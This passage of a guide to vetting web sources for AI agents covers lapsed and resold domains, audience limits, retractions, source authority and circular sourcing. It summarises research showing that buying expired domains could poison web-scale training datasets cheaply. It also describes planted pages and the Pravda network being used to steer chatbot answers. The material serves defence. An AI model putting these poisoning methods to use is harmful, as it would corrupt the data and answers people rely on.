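Chatbots did especially badly on questions about regional websites. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that 16% of those answers contained a risky site, and that the affected brands included about 40 with no local shop. Of these risky sites, 36% had a country ending such as .fr or a region's name in the domain, so a reviewer can't take a national-looking address as evidence that a company has a branch there. A reviewer also can't rely on a chatbot's description of a site. Perplexity presented the wrong page as the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy and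 recommended it as a starting point for authentic goods. In an answer about the shoemaker Birkenstock, ChatGPT warned that copies were common and then cited a dead domain as a source.

Podqi has a commercial interest in the subject, and one of the brands it tested, Madhappy, is a client. It wrote the questions itself and chose the brands in advance, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. It also classified the sites with different AI models in the two rounds of testing. All this makes the exact percentages a poor guide to everyday use.

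Another test also found that Perplexity did worst. In July 2026 the firm Searchable published results from more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Infobae reports that about one in 15 answers with web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. The rates were 10% for Perplexity, 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT. Gemini and ChatGPT ranked in the opposite order in Podqi's test, so the difference Podqi found between them may not hold for other questions.

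The results also depend on which brands are tested and what counts as a failure. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of AI services' answers about the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retail brands. That figure excludes harmless dead links. Large brands also fared better in Podqi's test, where answers about them included risky sites about half as often as answers about other brands, according to Clubic. Chatbots gave a warning in only four of the 125 affected answers about large brands.

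### How a good domain goes bad

A correct identification of the publisher can become outdated, because domain holders register names for short terms and must keep renewing them. If a holder stops paying, someone else can register the name and inherit the links and trust that the previous holder built up.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how far this exposed the datasets used to train AI models. It studied ten datasets, each a list of image addresses with labels or captions. Anyone who later used a list had to download the images themselves, and whoever controlled an address by then could supply a different image from the one the list's compilers had seen.

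The researchers looked up every domain from two data centres in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by the number of images hosted per dollar. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or about 40,000 images.

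Those shares are small, but earlier research had shown that certain attacks can work with 0.01% of the data or less. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker in that research could change both captions and images, while a domain buyer controls only the images. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed.

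This history concerns training data, but an allow list has the same weakness. Someone approves an address today, and the agent fetches whatever is there next year. Carlini and colleagues proposed storing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the content, so that the user can detect any difference from the original. Six of the ten datasets adopted their recommended checks. But a hash can't distinguish a hostile replacement from a harmless edit, and even resizing an image changes the hash. If a web page changes daily, a mismatch can only prompt someone to check the page, a problem that storing a snapshot avoids.

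A dead site on an allow list is a risk because somebody else could register its domain name, so the internal owner should remove it at once. Domain names that a chatbot invents carry a similar risk. *Holiday Shopping on ChatGPT Raises Scam Concerns* (Captain, 2025) describes an earlier Netcraft test in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models gave 97 domains for the websites of 50 brands. Of the 33 domains that the brands did not own, five belonged to unrelated companies and 28 were unregistered or inactive, so a scammer could have claimed some of those 28 later.

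Domains also change hands without lapsing. In 2025 a Hong Kong company bought the domain of FindArticles, a former archive of magazine and journal articles, and now uses it for unrelated, ad-funded content. An agent relying on an approval of the old archive would reach the new site. Occasionally a change of owner improves a domain. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, which summarises editors' discussions of frequently cited sources, aljazeera.com has carried the Al Jazeera news service only since 2011 and previously belonged to an unaffiliated magazine. A reviewer who approves archived pages has to know who controlled the domain when each page was archived.

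### One website, three ratings

A takeover of the whole company can be harder to notice, because the name, address and staff may stay the same. For example, Red Ventures, a marketing and media company, bought the technology site CNET in October 2020. In November 2022, CNET began publishing AI-generated articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and many contained errors or copied text.

Wikipedia's editors responded by dividing their rating by date. As Thubron, in *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating*, described it in 2024, there were three periods:

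| Period | Wikipedia's rating of CNET |
|---|---|
| Before October 2020 | Generally reliable |
| October 2020 to October 2022 | No consensus, because of declining editorial standards after the takeover |
| From November 2022 | Generally unreliable |

Slashdot's *AI-Generated Articles Prompt Wikipedia To Downgrade CNET's Reliability Rating* quotes a different version of the entry, in which the lowest rating ends in January 2023 and "no consensus" applies to everything else published since the takeover. The two versions differ on articles published after January 2023, so anyone who borrows a rating from a public list should save a copy of the entry and record the date they read it.

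Splitting the rating by date lets an agent keep using a CNET article from 2015 while its reviewers exclude one from December 2022. This works only if the system records publication dates and can filter by them. A filter that checks only the domain can't separate the two articles, since both are on cnet.com.

The ratings are the judgement of Wikipedia's editors, and CNET disputed part of the case against it. It said it was no longer actively using AI to create content and that reports of pressure to favour advertisers were false. Some editors wanted to downgrade every site that Red Ventures owned, but ZDNet, another of its technology sites, kept the highest rating. A change of owner is a good reason to review a site again, but the reviewer still has to look at what the site has published since. The media company Ziff Davis bought CNET in October 2024, so a rating from early 2024 can't reflect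 its current management.

### Ownership attestation in Copilot Studio

Some software requires the person building an agent to declare who owns a site. In Copilot Studio, a maker who adds public websites for Microsoft's Bing to search must confirm which of them belong to the maker's organisation. CIAOPS's blog post *The Critical Nature of Website Ownership Attestation in Microsoft Copilot Studio* quotes Microsoft's reason: the confirmation lets the tool access additional information from the site and return better answers. The post also interprets the confirmation as a legal declaration that transfers responsibility to the customer, which goes further than the reason it quotes.

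The attestation is a statement by the maker, who may be mistaken about a regional site or a domain that the organisation has let lapse. Even a true attestation doesn't make the site accurate. A company can own a help page that describes last year's product, and someone can confirm that ownership without reading the page.

Copilot Studio has a separate setting that lets makers mark a source as official if they know its information is strictly verified. Answers that use the source then start with a distinctive notice. Microsoft says the feature doesn't yet work with generative orchestration, one of the tool's two modes for choosing which sources to search, so makers who use that mode have to record their verification somewhere else. If they also turn on general web search, the agent mixes results from the listed sites with results from any public site Bing has indexed, and their verification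 doesn't cover the additional results.

An organisation that confirms it owns an outside site is making a false statement, and doing so gives it no permission to reuse the content. CIAOPS argues that being able to read a page without logging in does not give anyone a licence to use it, and that a site's terms may forbid automated copying. This is sound as a general warning, but much of the blog's discussion of copyright is about training a model on other people's work. Retrieving a passage and linking to it raises different legal questions, and the answers vary by country. CIAOPS also reports that Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims excludes the parts of Copilot Studio that run on Bing. An organisation should check this in its own contract.

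An organisation may not have the right to reuse everything on its own site, because some photographs or articles may be licensed for display there and nowhere else. The internal owner should therefore record reuse rights separately from the publisher's identity and include a copy of the licence or terms the organisation relies on.

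## Audience and factual status: what the page is for and what it claims

Once a reviewer knows who controls a page, they still need to determine which readers the publisher had in mind and what kind of statement the page makes. An agent that ignores either can mislead someone even if the page it cites contains no errors.

### True pages, wrong readers

Suppose someone buying a house in Glasgow asks how much tax they will pay. GOV.UK, the British government's website, has correct pages on Stamp Duty Land Tax whose wording closely matches the question, but that tax applies only in England and Northern Ireland. Scotland has its own tax on house purchases, with different rates. The sentence about where the tax applies may be in a different passage from the table of rates, so the model may never read it.

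A page written for another profession can do more harm. Doctors who treat heart failure usually start a beta blocker at a low dose and increase it in steps, often by doubling it no sooner than every two weeks, while they check the patient's pulse, blood pressure and symptoms. A guideline for prescribers can give the schedule in one line because its readers know about the checks. A patient who gets only that line from an agent may double the dose without those checks. Citing a patient leaflet to a doctor is safer but useless, because the leaflet refers dosing questions to a doctor.

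A software page can be correct for one version and wrong for another. In Python 2, an old version of the programming language, 7 / 2 gives 3, because dividing two whole numbers discards the remainder. In Python 3 it gives 3.5. A programmer who relies on the Python 2 page while using Python 3 will get a different result from the one they expect, with no error message. The official documentation for both versions is on docs.python.org, so a domain filter can't separate them.

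Publishers often leave the audience unstated because their usual readers know it. The reviewer can look for clues such as currencies, named laws and agencies, a notice for health professionals, a version number in the web address, or unexplained abbreviations. A page's language is a poor guide to its intended readers' country, especially if the page is in English.

### Recording the audience as a limit

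The reviewer should store the audience in fields that software can compare with a question:

| Page | Limit to record | Retrieve for | Keep back from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp Duty Land Tax rates | Property in England or Northern Ireland | Someone buying in Leeds | Someone buying in Glasgow |
| Beta blocker schedule for prescribers | Reader is a prescriber | A doctor logged in to a hospital's agent | A patient |
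| Division in Python 2 | Python 2 only | Someone maintaining an old program | Someone using Python 3 |

The limit has to describe the fact that determines the answer. For the house purchase, that is the property's location, so an agent that guesses the country from the user's internet connection will be wrong about a Glasgow resident buying in Leeds.

Software should apply the limits before it ranks passages. If it ranks first, keeps the top five and then removes four that don't fit, the model has only one passage left, even though the sixth and seventh may have fit. An instruction in the prompt is a weak substitute, as the Icelandic team found with its list of trusted sites.

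The question often omits the fact that the filter needs, but the agent can get it from a login or by asking the user. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a chatbot for British government guidance that at first gave no answer to some ambiguous questions. Its developers then let it ask the user for clarification. If the user doesn't reply, an agent could still give the tax rates and name the places they cover, but it should not give a patient the prescriber's schedule.

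An empty audience field should mean that nobody has checked who the page is for. A reviewer who has checked and found no limit on the audience should record that. On subjects such as medicine, the software should hold back pages where this field is empty.

The limit also has to reach the model. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GOV.UK Chat splits pages at their headings and gives the model each passage with the page's description and the headings above it. A passage of tax rates would then keep any heading above it that names the country.

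### Nine kinds of statement

Factual status determines whether the agent may state a page's content as fact, must attribute it to someone, or may not cite the page at all.

| Status | Signs on the page | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | Issuing body, document number, start date already past, no notice of repeal | Cite as fact for the people and places it covers |
| Reference | Explains or tabulates, names its sources, shows an editor or revision date | Cite as fact, or cite the original it names |
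| News report | Date, reporter's name, named people quoted | Cite events as fact as of that date, and quotations as the speaker's view |
| Opinion | Labels such as "comment" or "guest column", first person, arguments about what should happen | Cite as the author's view |
| Marketing | The publisher's own product or company as the subject, superlatives, prices, a "sponsored" label | Cite as the company's claim |
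| Draft or proposal | "Draft", "bill" or "consultation", a closing date for comments | Cite as what its author proposes |
| Satire or fiction | A humour label, an "about" page that admits it, a date of 1 April, organisations or events that don't exist | Do not cite |
| Withdrawn | A withdrawal notice, often with a link to a replacement | Do not cite for the present position |
| Retracted | "RETRACTED" in the title, a notice from the journal | Do not cite as support |

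A ministry may withdraw guidance that was right when it was published, so an agent can still cite it to show what the guidance was in, for example, 2019. But a journal retracts a paper because of problems with the paper itself, so the findings were no more reliable before the retraction notice. If a page is withdrawn or retracted after it has been admitted as a source, it needs to be vetted again.

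"Cite as fact" means only that the kind of page is suitable. The reviewer still has to ask whether this publisher is an authority on the claim.

Marketing needs an extra check, because a company's description of itself can be entirely made up. ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, whose website claimed more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage. Reporters investigating the Texas businessman behind the company briefly feared they had missed a multinational. Google's AI Overview appeared to confirm the company's claims and listed it among the winners of an award mentioned on its site.

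The company is legally registered, so a search of the company register would have found it. But its phone numbers were dead, the reporters found no trace of its executives, and its domain dated from that year. The page's code contained a leftover message telling the site's maker to request a missing feature in the "next prompt". ProPublica concluded that everything on the site appeared to be fictional. Citing the figure of 850 employees as the company's own claim would still have spread it, so if a reviewer can't confirm that a business operates roughly as described, it is safer to classify the page as fiction.

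### What the Icelandic reviewers objected to

The reviewers in the Icelandic study wrote 77 comments explaining why they had flagged web pages. Einarsson and colleagues had a language model sort the comments by reason, then checked every one themselves. A comment could give several reasons. The most common were that the page came from a partisan or otherwise non-objective outlet (17 comments), that it was an opinion piece or editorial (16), and that the answer cited a secondary report when a primary source was available (15). Missing references and personal blogs came up seven times each, and Wikipedia six times. These counts cover only comments on flagged pages, so they don't show how common each problem is on the web.

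The prompt already had a rule that the model should cite the sites of parties and advocacy groups only for the group's own position, not as evidence for facts. The rule is right, but the model had to identify such pages by itself during a search. If a reviewer has recorded each page's status beforehand, software can enforce the rule.

Several comments show that a page can suit one sentence and not another. One reviewer flagged a source when an answer used it for facts, but called it very appropriate in an answer about what people were saying in the public debate. Another objected when an answer cited a page for an argument that the page's author was attacking. An agent that reports someone's view should take it from that person or a supporter, since an opponent may summarise it briefly or unfairly.

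When a page is a secondary report, a reviewer can admit the original instead. This would address the complaints about one answer that cited a news story based on a Facebook post and another that cited a loose translation of an article.

The news portal Vísir shows why one rating for a whole domain is too coarse. In a national survey, 61% of respondents with an opinion rated Vísir independent of political interests, almost the same share as for the public broadcaster. Its pages received eight flags, and only those on contributed opinion pieces were for untrustworthiness. A high rating for the domain would let the agent cite those pieces as news, while a low one would exclude reporting that nobody had called untrustworthy. The reviewer should give the opinion section its own status, or label individual pages if their addresses don't show their section.

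### A joke that lost its label

In 2020 Ben Black, who runs the community news site Cwmbran Life in Wales, published an April Fools' story claiming that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He invented the number and a quotation from a resident. That afternoon he marked the story as a prank.

The BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* reports that five years later, Black searched for his old stories and found Google's AI showing users the claim that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. A website for learner drivers also repeated the claim. A larger news site had copied the story the day after he published it, and he had never managed to get the copy removed.

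Black's own page was clearly labelled as humour, but correcting one page doesn't change the copies, and it isn't certain which page Google's system used. A reviewer who saw only a copy would have found an ordinary news story with no humour label and perhaps a different date. The reviewer could catch the error by looking for the record at Guinness, the organisation the claim depends on. The word "reportedly" in the AI's answer gave readers little protection because the answer didn't identify who had reported the record.

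Some hoaxes are never labeled. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. According to *Search engines* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, the answer cited a false article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the system. The ABC link made the answer look better sourced, but a reviewer who opened it would have found no support for the claim.

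### Retracted papers

Language models don't reliably recall which papers have been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models with no web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. These were easy cases because the papers had attracted a lot of attention and were retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

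The models did much better when the text said that the paper was retracted. Three papers in a separate set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the three models recognised the retraction in eight of the nine cases. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an easy precaution is to check that the label remains when software extracts the text, and to restore it if it doesn't.

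Asking a model to find bad papers by reading them doesn't work. When Thelwall asked the same models whether published articles contained clear errors, the answer was yes for 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and the journal, so a screen based on those answers would reject most of the literature.

Web access helps AI tools with retracted papers less than one might expect. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine AI tools between June and September 2025. They asked each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted papers: two about the general topic, one requesting a summary, and two about whether and why the journal had retracted the paper. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for researchers,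 did not do so for any paper.

The overviews matter most here, because a user who asks about a topic has no reason to suspect a particular paper. Microsoft Copilot included a retracted paper without warning for two of the 15 topics, and SciSpace did so for eight. The researchers suggest that some research tools rely on databases that don't regularly pick up changes from services such as PubMed. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. The tested versions are now more than a year old, so the percentages have probably changed. The check is still needed even when a tool is known as an academic search engine.

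Mentioning a retracted paper is not in itself a mistake. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions such as which study had reached a certain conclusion about stem cells. The study was always a retracted one, so naming it was correct. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers, but more than a third of those 74 failed to warn about the retraction. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, mostly because it made up its references in 82 answers, so a simple count of retracted papers would have ranked it best.

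*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that makes this distinction:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim).

An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, scores 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. A neutral account of a retraction does not lower the score. Because retractions are rare, a system that cites widely may average about 0.998 without checking anything. A team should therefore run the test on subjects with many retractions, where a careless system would score noticeably lower.

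Before admitting a paper, the reviewer can look up its identifier in Retraction Watch, a database of retractions, or Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The reviewer should not rely on the page itself, because a copy archived before the retraction won't mention it, which is the same problem as with the copies of Black's story.

### GOV.UK Chat: selection by document type

GOV.UK Chat applies this kind of classification to GOV.UK, which has more than 700,000 pages. The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds GOV.UK Chat and lets it answer only from guidance published on the site. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record published in October 2025, estimates that about 100,000 pages remain after filtering.

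The filter uses each page's metadata, such as its document type. Its main purpose is to protect privacy by removing whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data. It also removes content that GDS considers unsuitable for a chatbot. Filtering by type is quick but crude, since it discards harmless pages of excluded types and can miss personal data on pages of permitted types.

A configuration file lists the types. *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* gives a command that prints the list in a more readable form, so a policy official can check what the chatbot may use without reading code.

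A second list handles exceptions. *Excluding content from the index* explains how developers bar a single page by its content ID, for example because it contains personal data. They then run a separate command to delete any passages from that page already in the search index. Anyone copying the design should include the deletion step, because barring a page from future indexing doesn't remove passages the agent can already find.

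Filtering leaves many pages that match a question equally well. GDS reviewed every document type on GOV.UK and worked with content design specialists to set ranking weights. Alongside similarity of meaning, the weights favour more current and relevant material. They can distinguish between two kinds of page from the same publisher, unlike weights for broad categories such as "government source".

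The design relies on one publisher labelling all its pages the same way. An organisation that draws on many sites has to assign the types itself. GOV.UK's document types would also not be enough for the Glasgow house buyer, because they don't show which part of the country a page covers.

GDS reports that the accuracy of answers rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. It credits its data scientists and improvements in the underlying AI models. During development, GDS also rewrote the prompts, added software that routes different kinds of question, and introduced checks on questions and answers. The results don't show how many of the 14 percentage points came from selecting and weighting pages.

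Assessors called an answer accurate only if it met all the standards for published content, and many of the answers that failed got part of the question right. GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) received an accurate answer.

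## Authority: whether this publisher should be believed on this claim

A page can have a known publisher, the right audience and a suitable status, and still be a bad source for the sentence an agent wants to write. Authority is a publisher's standing to be believed on a particular kind of claim. The same publisher can have it for one sentence and lack it for the next. Take the maker of a phone:

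| Claim | Best publisher | Standing of the maker's own page |
|---|---|---|
| The phone weighs 190 grams | The maker | Strong, since it measures the product and anyone with scales can check |
| The battery lasts two days | A laboratory that states its test conditions | Weak, since the maker chooses the conditions |
| It is the best phone under £500 | A tester who compared it with rivals | Very weak, since the maker is a contestant |
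| Batteries have caught fire | A product safety regulator | Weak, since the maker has a reason to play it down |
| The maker blames cheap chargers | The maker | Strong, since this is a claim about its own position |

Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking belongs in the third row, because he was judging a contest he had entered.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid to score each pairing of ten subject areas and six kinds of publication from 1 to 5. A personal blog, for example, may be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Ten specialists in each subject scored the pairings independently and agreed closely. The grid is a good starting point for a reviewer, but it grades kinds of publication, so it can't separate a careful blog from a careless one. It also gives a drug company's page the same score for a tablet's ingredients as for the claim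 that the tablet is better than its rivals. A second grid in the same study, which compares a page's purpose with what the user needs, catches some of those cases.

### Which source to prefer

If several pages support a claim, the reviewer should first look for the body that made the rule or produced the result, such as the legislature or tax authority for a tax rate, the court for a ruling, or the statistical office for an unemployment figure. Edited secondary sources, such as established newspapers and textbooks, come next, since their publishers check claims before publication and correct errors afterwards. Company blogs, personal sites and news aggregators come last.

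The most important exception to this order is an organisation's account of its own conduct. A prison service knows more than anyone about how its guards treat prisoners, but it also has the most to lose from disclosing mistreatment. An inspector, a court or a newspaper that obtained the documents is a better source, though the prison service's page is still the best source for its response. Likewise, CNET's denial that advertisers influenced its coverage reliably shows CNET's position but is weak evidence that they had no influence.

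A paper is the best source for what its researchers measured, but a review that pools many trials is a better source for whether a drug works. A statute gives the exact words of the law, but an agent may need court decisions or official guidance to learn how they apply. On a narrow technical matter, a specialist's blog can be a better source than a national newspaper if the specialist has a record that others in the field can check.

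### Lateral reading

A publisher's own site is a poor guide to whether the publisher is credible. Lateral reading means leaving the page early to see what others say about its publisher. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, described the habit in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019). They watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites.

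In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for American children's doctors. The American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller group that broke away after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. The historians were split, and most students did not choose the Academy. Historians and students tended to stay on the page and judge it by its logo, layout, references and web address. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look up the organisations, and reached better conclusions in less time.

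The study was small, and fact-checkers do this for a living, so the result doesn't show that anyone who copies the habit will do as well. The habit works because a publisher controls everything on its own page and much less of what appears elsewhere.

In October 2026, ChatGPT cited a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), the site's code labelled its articles as news and described the outlet as reporting on Kalamazoo, Michigan. NPR found only 16 stories, all about one Democratic candidate for Congress. A security firm, VisionHeight, connected the site to 36 others that promoted mostly Democrats. NPR could not find out who ran them, but a reviewer would still have enough evidence to refuse the site as a news source.

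A site's rate of publication can also help show whether it is credible. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a supposed American think tank whose website published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with an author's name. A researcher at the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, found that an advertising firm had created the site with money from the Israeli government. Someone who read only one of the reports might have thought it looked respectable.

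The reviewer should search for the publisher's name, excluding the publisher's own site, and open the results rather than rely on an AI summary. The summary may draw on the site being vetted, as happened with the fictional oil company in Texas.

### Ratings by Wikipedia's editors and by NewsGuard

Wikipedia's editors have already rated many well-known publishers in their perennial sources list, which covers publishers whose reliability they have debated repeatedly, or at least once in a formal request for comment. Besides the three grades that CNET has received, the list uses "deprecated" for sources that editors should normally not cite at all. Editors consider a publisher's reputation for accuracy and fact-checking, but they don't use a points system. A publisher missing from the list has no rating, good or bad.

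The list's best feature is that it can rate one publisher differently on different subjects. Editors have rated Rolling Stone as generally reliable on culture but generally unreliable on politics, and have made a similar distinction between Fox News's political coverage and its other news. Each entry also links to the debates behind it, so a reviewer can see whether the objections apply to the claim.

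NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, has journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria. The two worth the most are not repeatedly publishing false content (22 points) and gathering information responsibly (18). Corrections, headlines and the separation of news from opinion account for another 35. The remaining 25 are for disclosing ownership, advertising, management and authors' names. A site can therefore lose a quarter of its points without publishing anything false, so a reviewer should read the breakdown as well as the total.

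*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into a single set covering 11,520 domains. High correlation means that raters rank sites in a similar order, but it doesn't establish where an organisation should set its cutoff for admitting sites. Raters can also agree and be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption.

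Coverage is a bigger practical problem. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) defines a credibility rate this way:

credibility rate = cited sources rated mostly factual or better ÷ all cited sources that have a rating.

If an agent cites ten sites and only four have ratings, all of them good, its rate of good ratings is 100%, even though nobody has assessed the other six. Anyone who uses such a measure should also report the share of cited sites that are unrated.

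### Agreement between pages that share an origin

If no rating exists, agreement between pages can support a claim, but copies add no evidence. Suppose pages on some subject are wrong one time in five. If three authors each checked the claim and their errors are unrelated, the probability that all three pages are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%. If two of the authors copied the third, the probability is still 0.2. When pages end up citing one another, the problem is called circular sourcing.

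Lily Ray, a search-marketing specialist, describes asking Perplexity for the latest news about search in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026). The answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" released by Google. Google had not named its core updates in years, so she checked the two citations. Both led to marketing agencies' blogs that had published AI-generated accounts of an update that never happened. The story spread to more websites, and months later answers from ChatGPT and Google's own AI search features still included explanations of how the update had changed rankings.

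Ray's theory is that a model invented the detail, then automated sites copied it from the model and from one another. She didn't trace the order in which the pages appeared, so the theory hasn't been confirmed. Whether or not it is right, counting pages would have misled a reviewer, because several agreed on the detail but Google, the authority on what it has released, had made no announcement.

In January 2026 Ray tried this deliberately by publishing an article on her own blog about another invented update, which she said Google had approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews repeated the claim, although hers was the only site making it. ChatGPT repeated it too, but noted that it didn't match Google's formal communications. Ray believes AI systems treat repetition as consensus, but her test, like Germain's, suggests that a single source is sometimes enough.

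### The Pravda network

The Pravda network repeats claims on a much larger scale, through about 150 websites that promote the Russian government's views in many languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network produces no original content and republishes material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Ten Pravda pages that agree may therefore all trace back to a single source outside the network.

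*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that ten leading chatbots tested by NewsGuard repeated false claims spread by the network in 33% of responses. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 48.2% of responses identified the material as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive. NewsGuard considered the network's flooding of the web a deliberate effort to influence AI models, which others call "LLM grooming".

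Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different figure. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, for a total of 416 responses. Only 5% supported the false claims. 34 responses (about 8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support a claim. Almost all the citations came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that the likelier cause was a data void, a subject with little reliable material to find.

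They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The first two objections are fair. The third fits less well with The Decoder's breakdown, which counts the flagged claims separately. Their own study is also limited. Its 416 responses cover only 13 questions, three of which concerned claims that major media had widely debunked.

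The two explanations also overlap. An operator who wants to influence chatbots would do best to publish where nobody else has, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. Citations that appear only for obscure questions are therefore as consistent with deliberate exploitation of gaps as with accident. The study does show that the network had not taken over answers on well-covered subjects.

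Later tests support the view that coverage matters. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries in search engines did worse, and Bing's failed more than half the time. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

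Even when a claim is about a famous person, there may be little reliable coverage of it if it is new. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

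A rule such as "use a claim only if three sites support it" would give little protection against a network of 150 sites, which can easily supply three. It is safer to let the agent answer that it found no reliable source.

### Tracing pages to independent origins

A reviewer who has several pages in agreement can find out how many origins they have in six steps.

1. Write the claim as one sentence, including its most specific detail, such as a name, date or number. For Ray's case this would be "Google released a core update called 'Perspective' in September 2025".
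2. On each page, find the basis for the claim: a link, a named document, a quoted person or the author's own observation. Follow it back until the trail reaches someone with first-hand knowledge or stops.
3. Search for distinctive wording in quotation marks. Pages that share an odd phrase or the same mistake have probably copied from one another, even if they cite nothing. Archived copies help to establish which came first, since a publisher can change the date on a page.
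4. Check whether the pages share an owner or a funder. Two sites with different names and the same operator count as one.
5. Group the pages that lead to the same place, and count the groups.
6. For each group, ask whether the person or body at the origin could have known. A marketing agency cannot know of a Google update that Google hasn't announced, unless it has a source inside the company or has measured a change in rankings itself.

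Two news reports belong to the same group if they rely on the same press release, even if both newspapers are excellent, and to separate groups if each newspaper interviewed a different witness. If every report of a claim traces back to a page that states no basis for it, the claim has no established origin and the reviewer should reject it, however many pages repeat it. A single origin can be enough if it has authority on the claim. For example, the wording of a statute doesn't need confirmation from a second publisher.

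### Letting a model judge the sources

This work takes time, but language models are good at one part of it, sorting pages into kinds. Seo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, make five sorts of judgement about web citations, including the subject and type of each source. They compared its answers with the majority view of three people on samples of 200. Agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would be perfect.

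Search-equipped models choose sources less well. The same researchers gave ten of them 11,200 real questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and used the grid of subjects and publication types to score 761,495 of the models' citations. Of these, 27.1% came from an unsuitable kind of source. For most models, the rate was nearly twice as high in fields such as medicine and finance as elsewhere. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of citations, official institutions 17.5% and research 8.8%. The true failure rate is probably higher, because the researchers could not retrieve many forum pages.

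Models from the same company tended to choose similar kinds of sources. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in source suitability, so switching to a company's larger model is unlikely to help much. The company that did best on suitability did badly on citation accuracy. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations came from unsuitable sources, compared with 30.1% of Claude Haiku's, but 42.3% of GPT-5's citations misrepresented the source, compared with 12.3% of Claude Haiku's. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

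Judging what a page argues is harder than judging its type. For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected 2,183 search results in nine languages on subjects of Russian propaganda. Trained annotators marked 388 of them as supporting a propaganda narrative. A list of known propaganda domains caught 35% of those, and only 43% of its flags were correct, which works out to about 136 pages caught, 252 missed and 180 wrongly flagged. Much of the supporting material was on mainstream sites that no such list includes.

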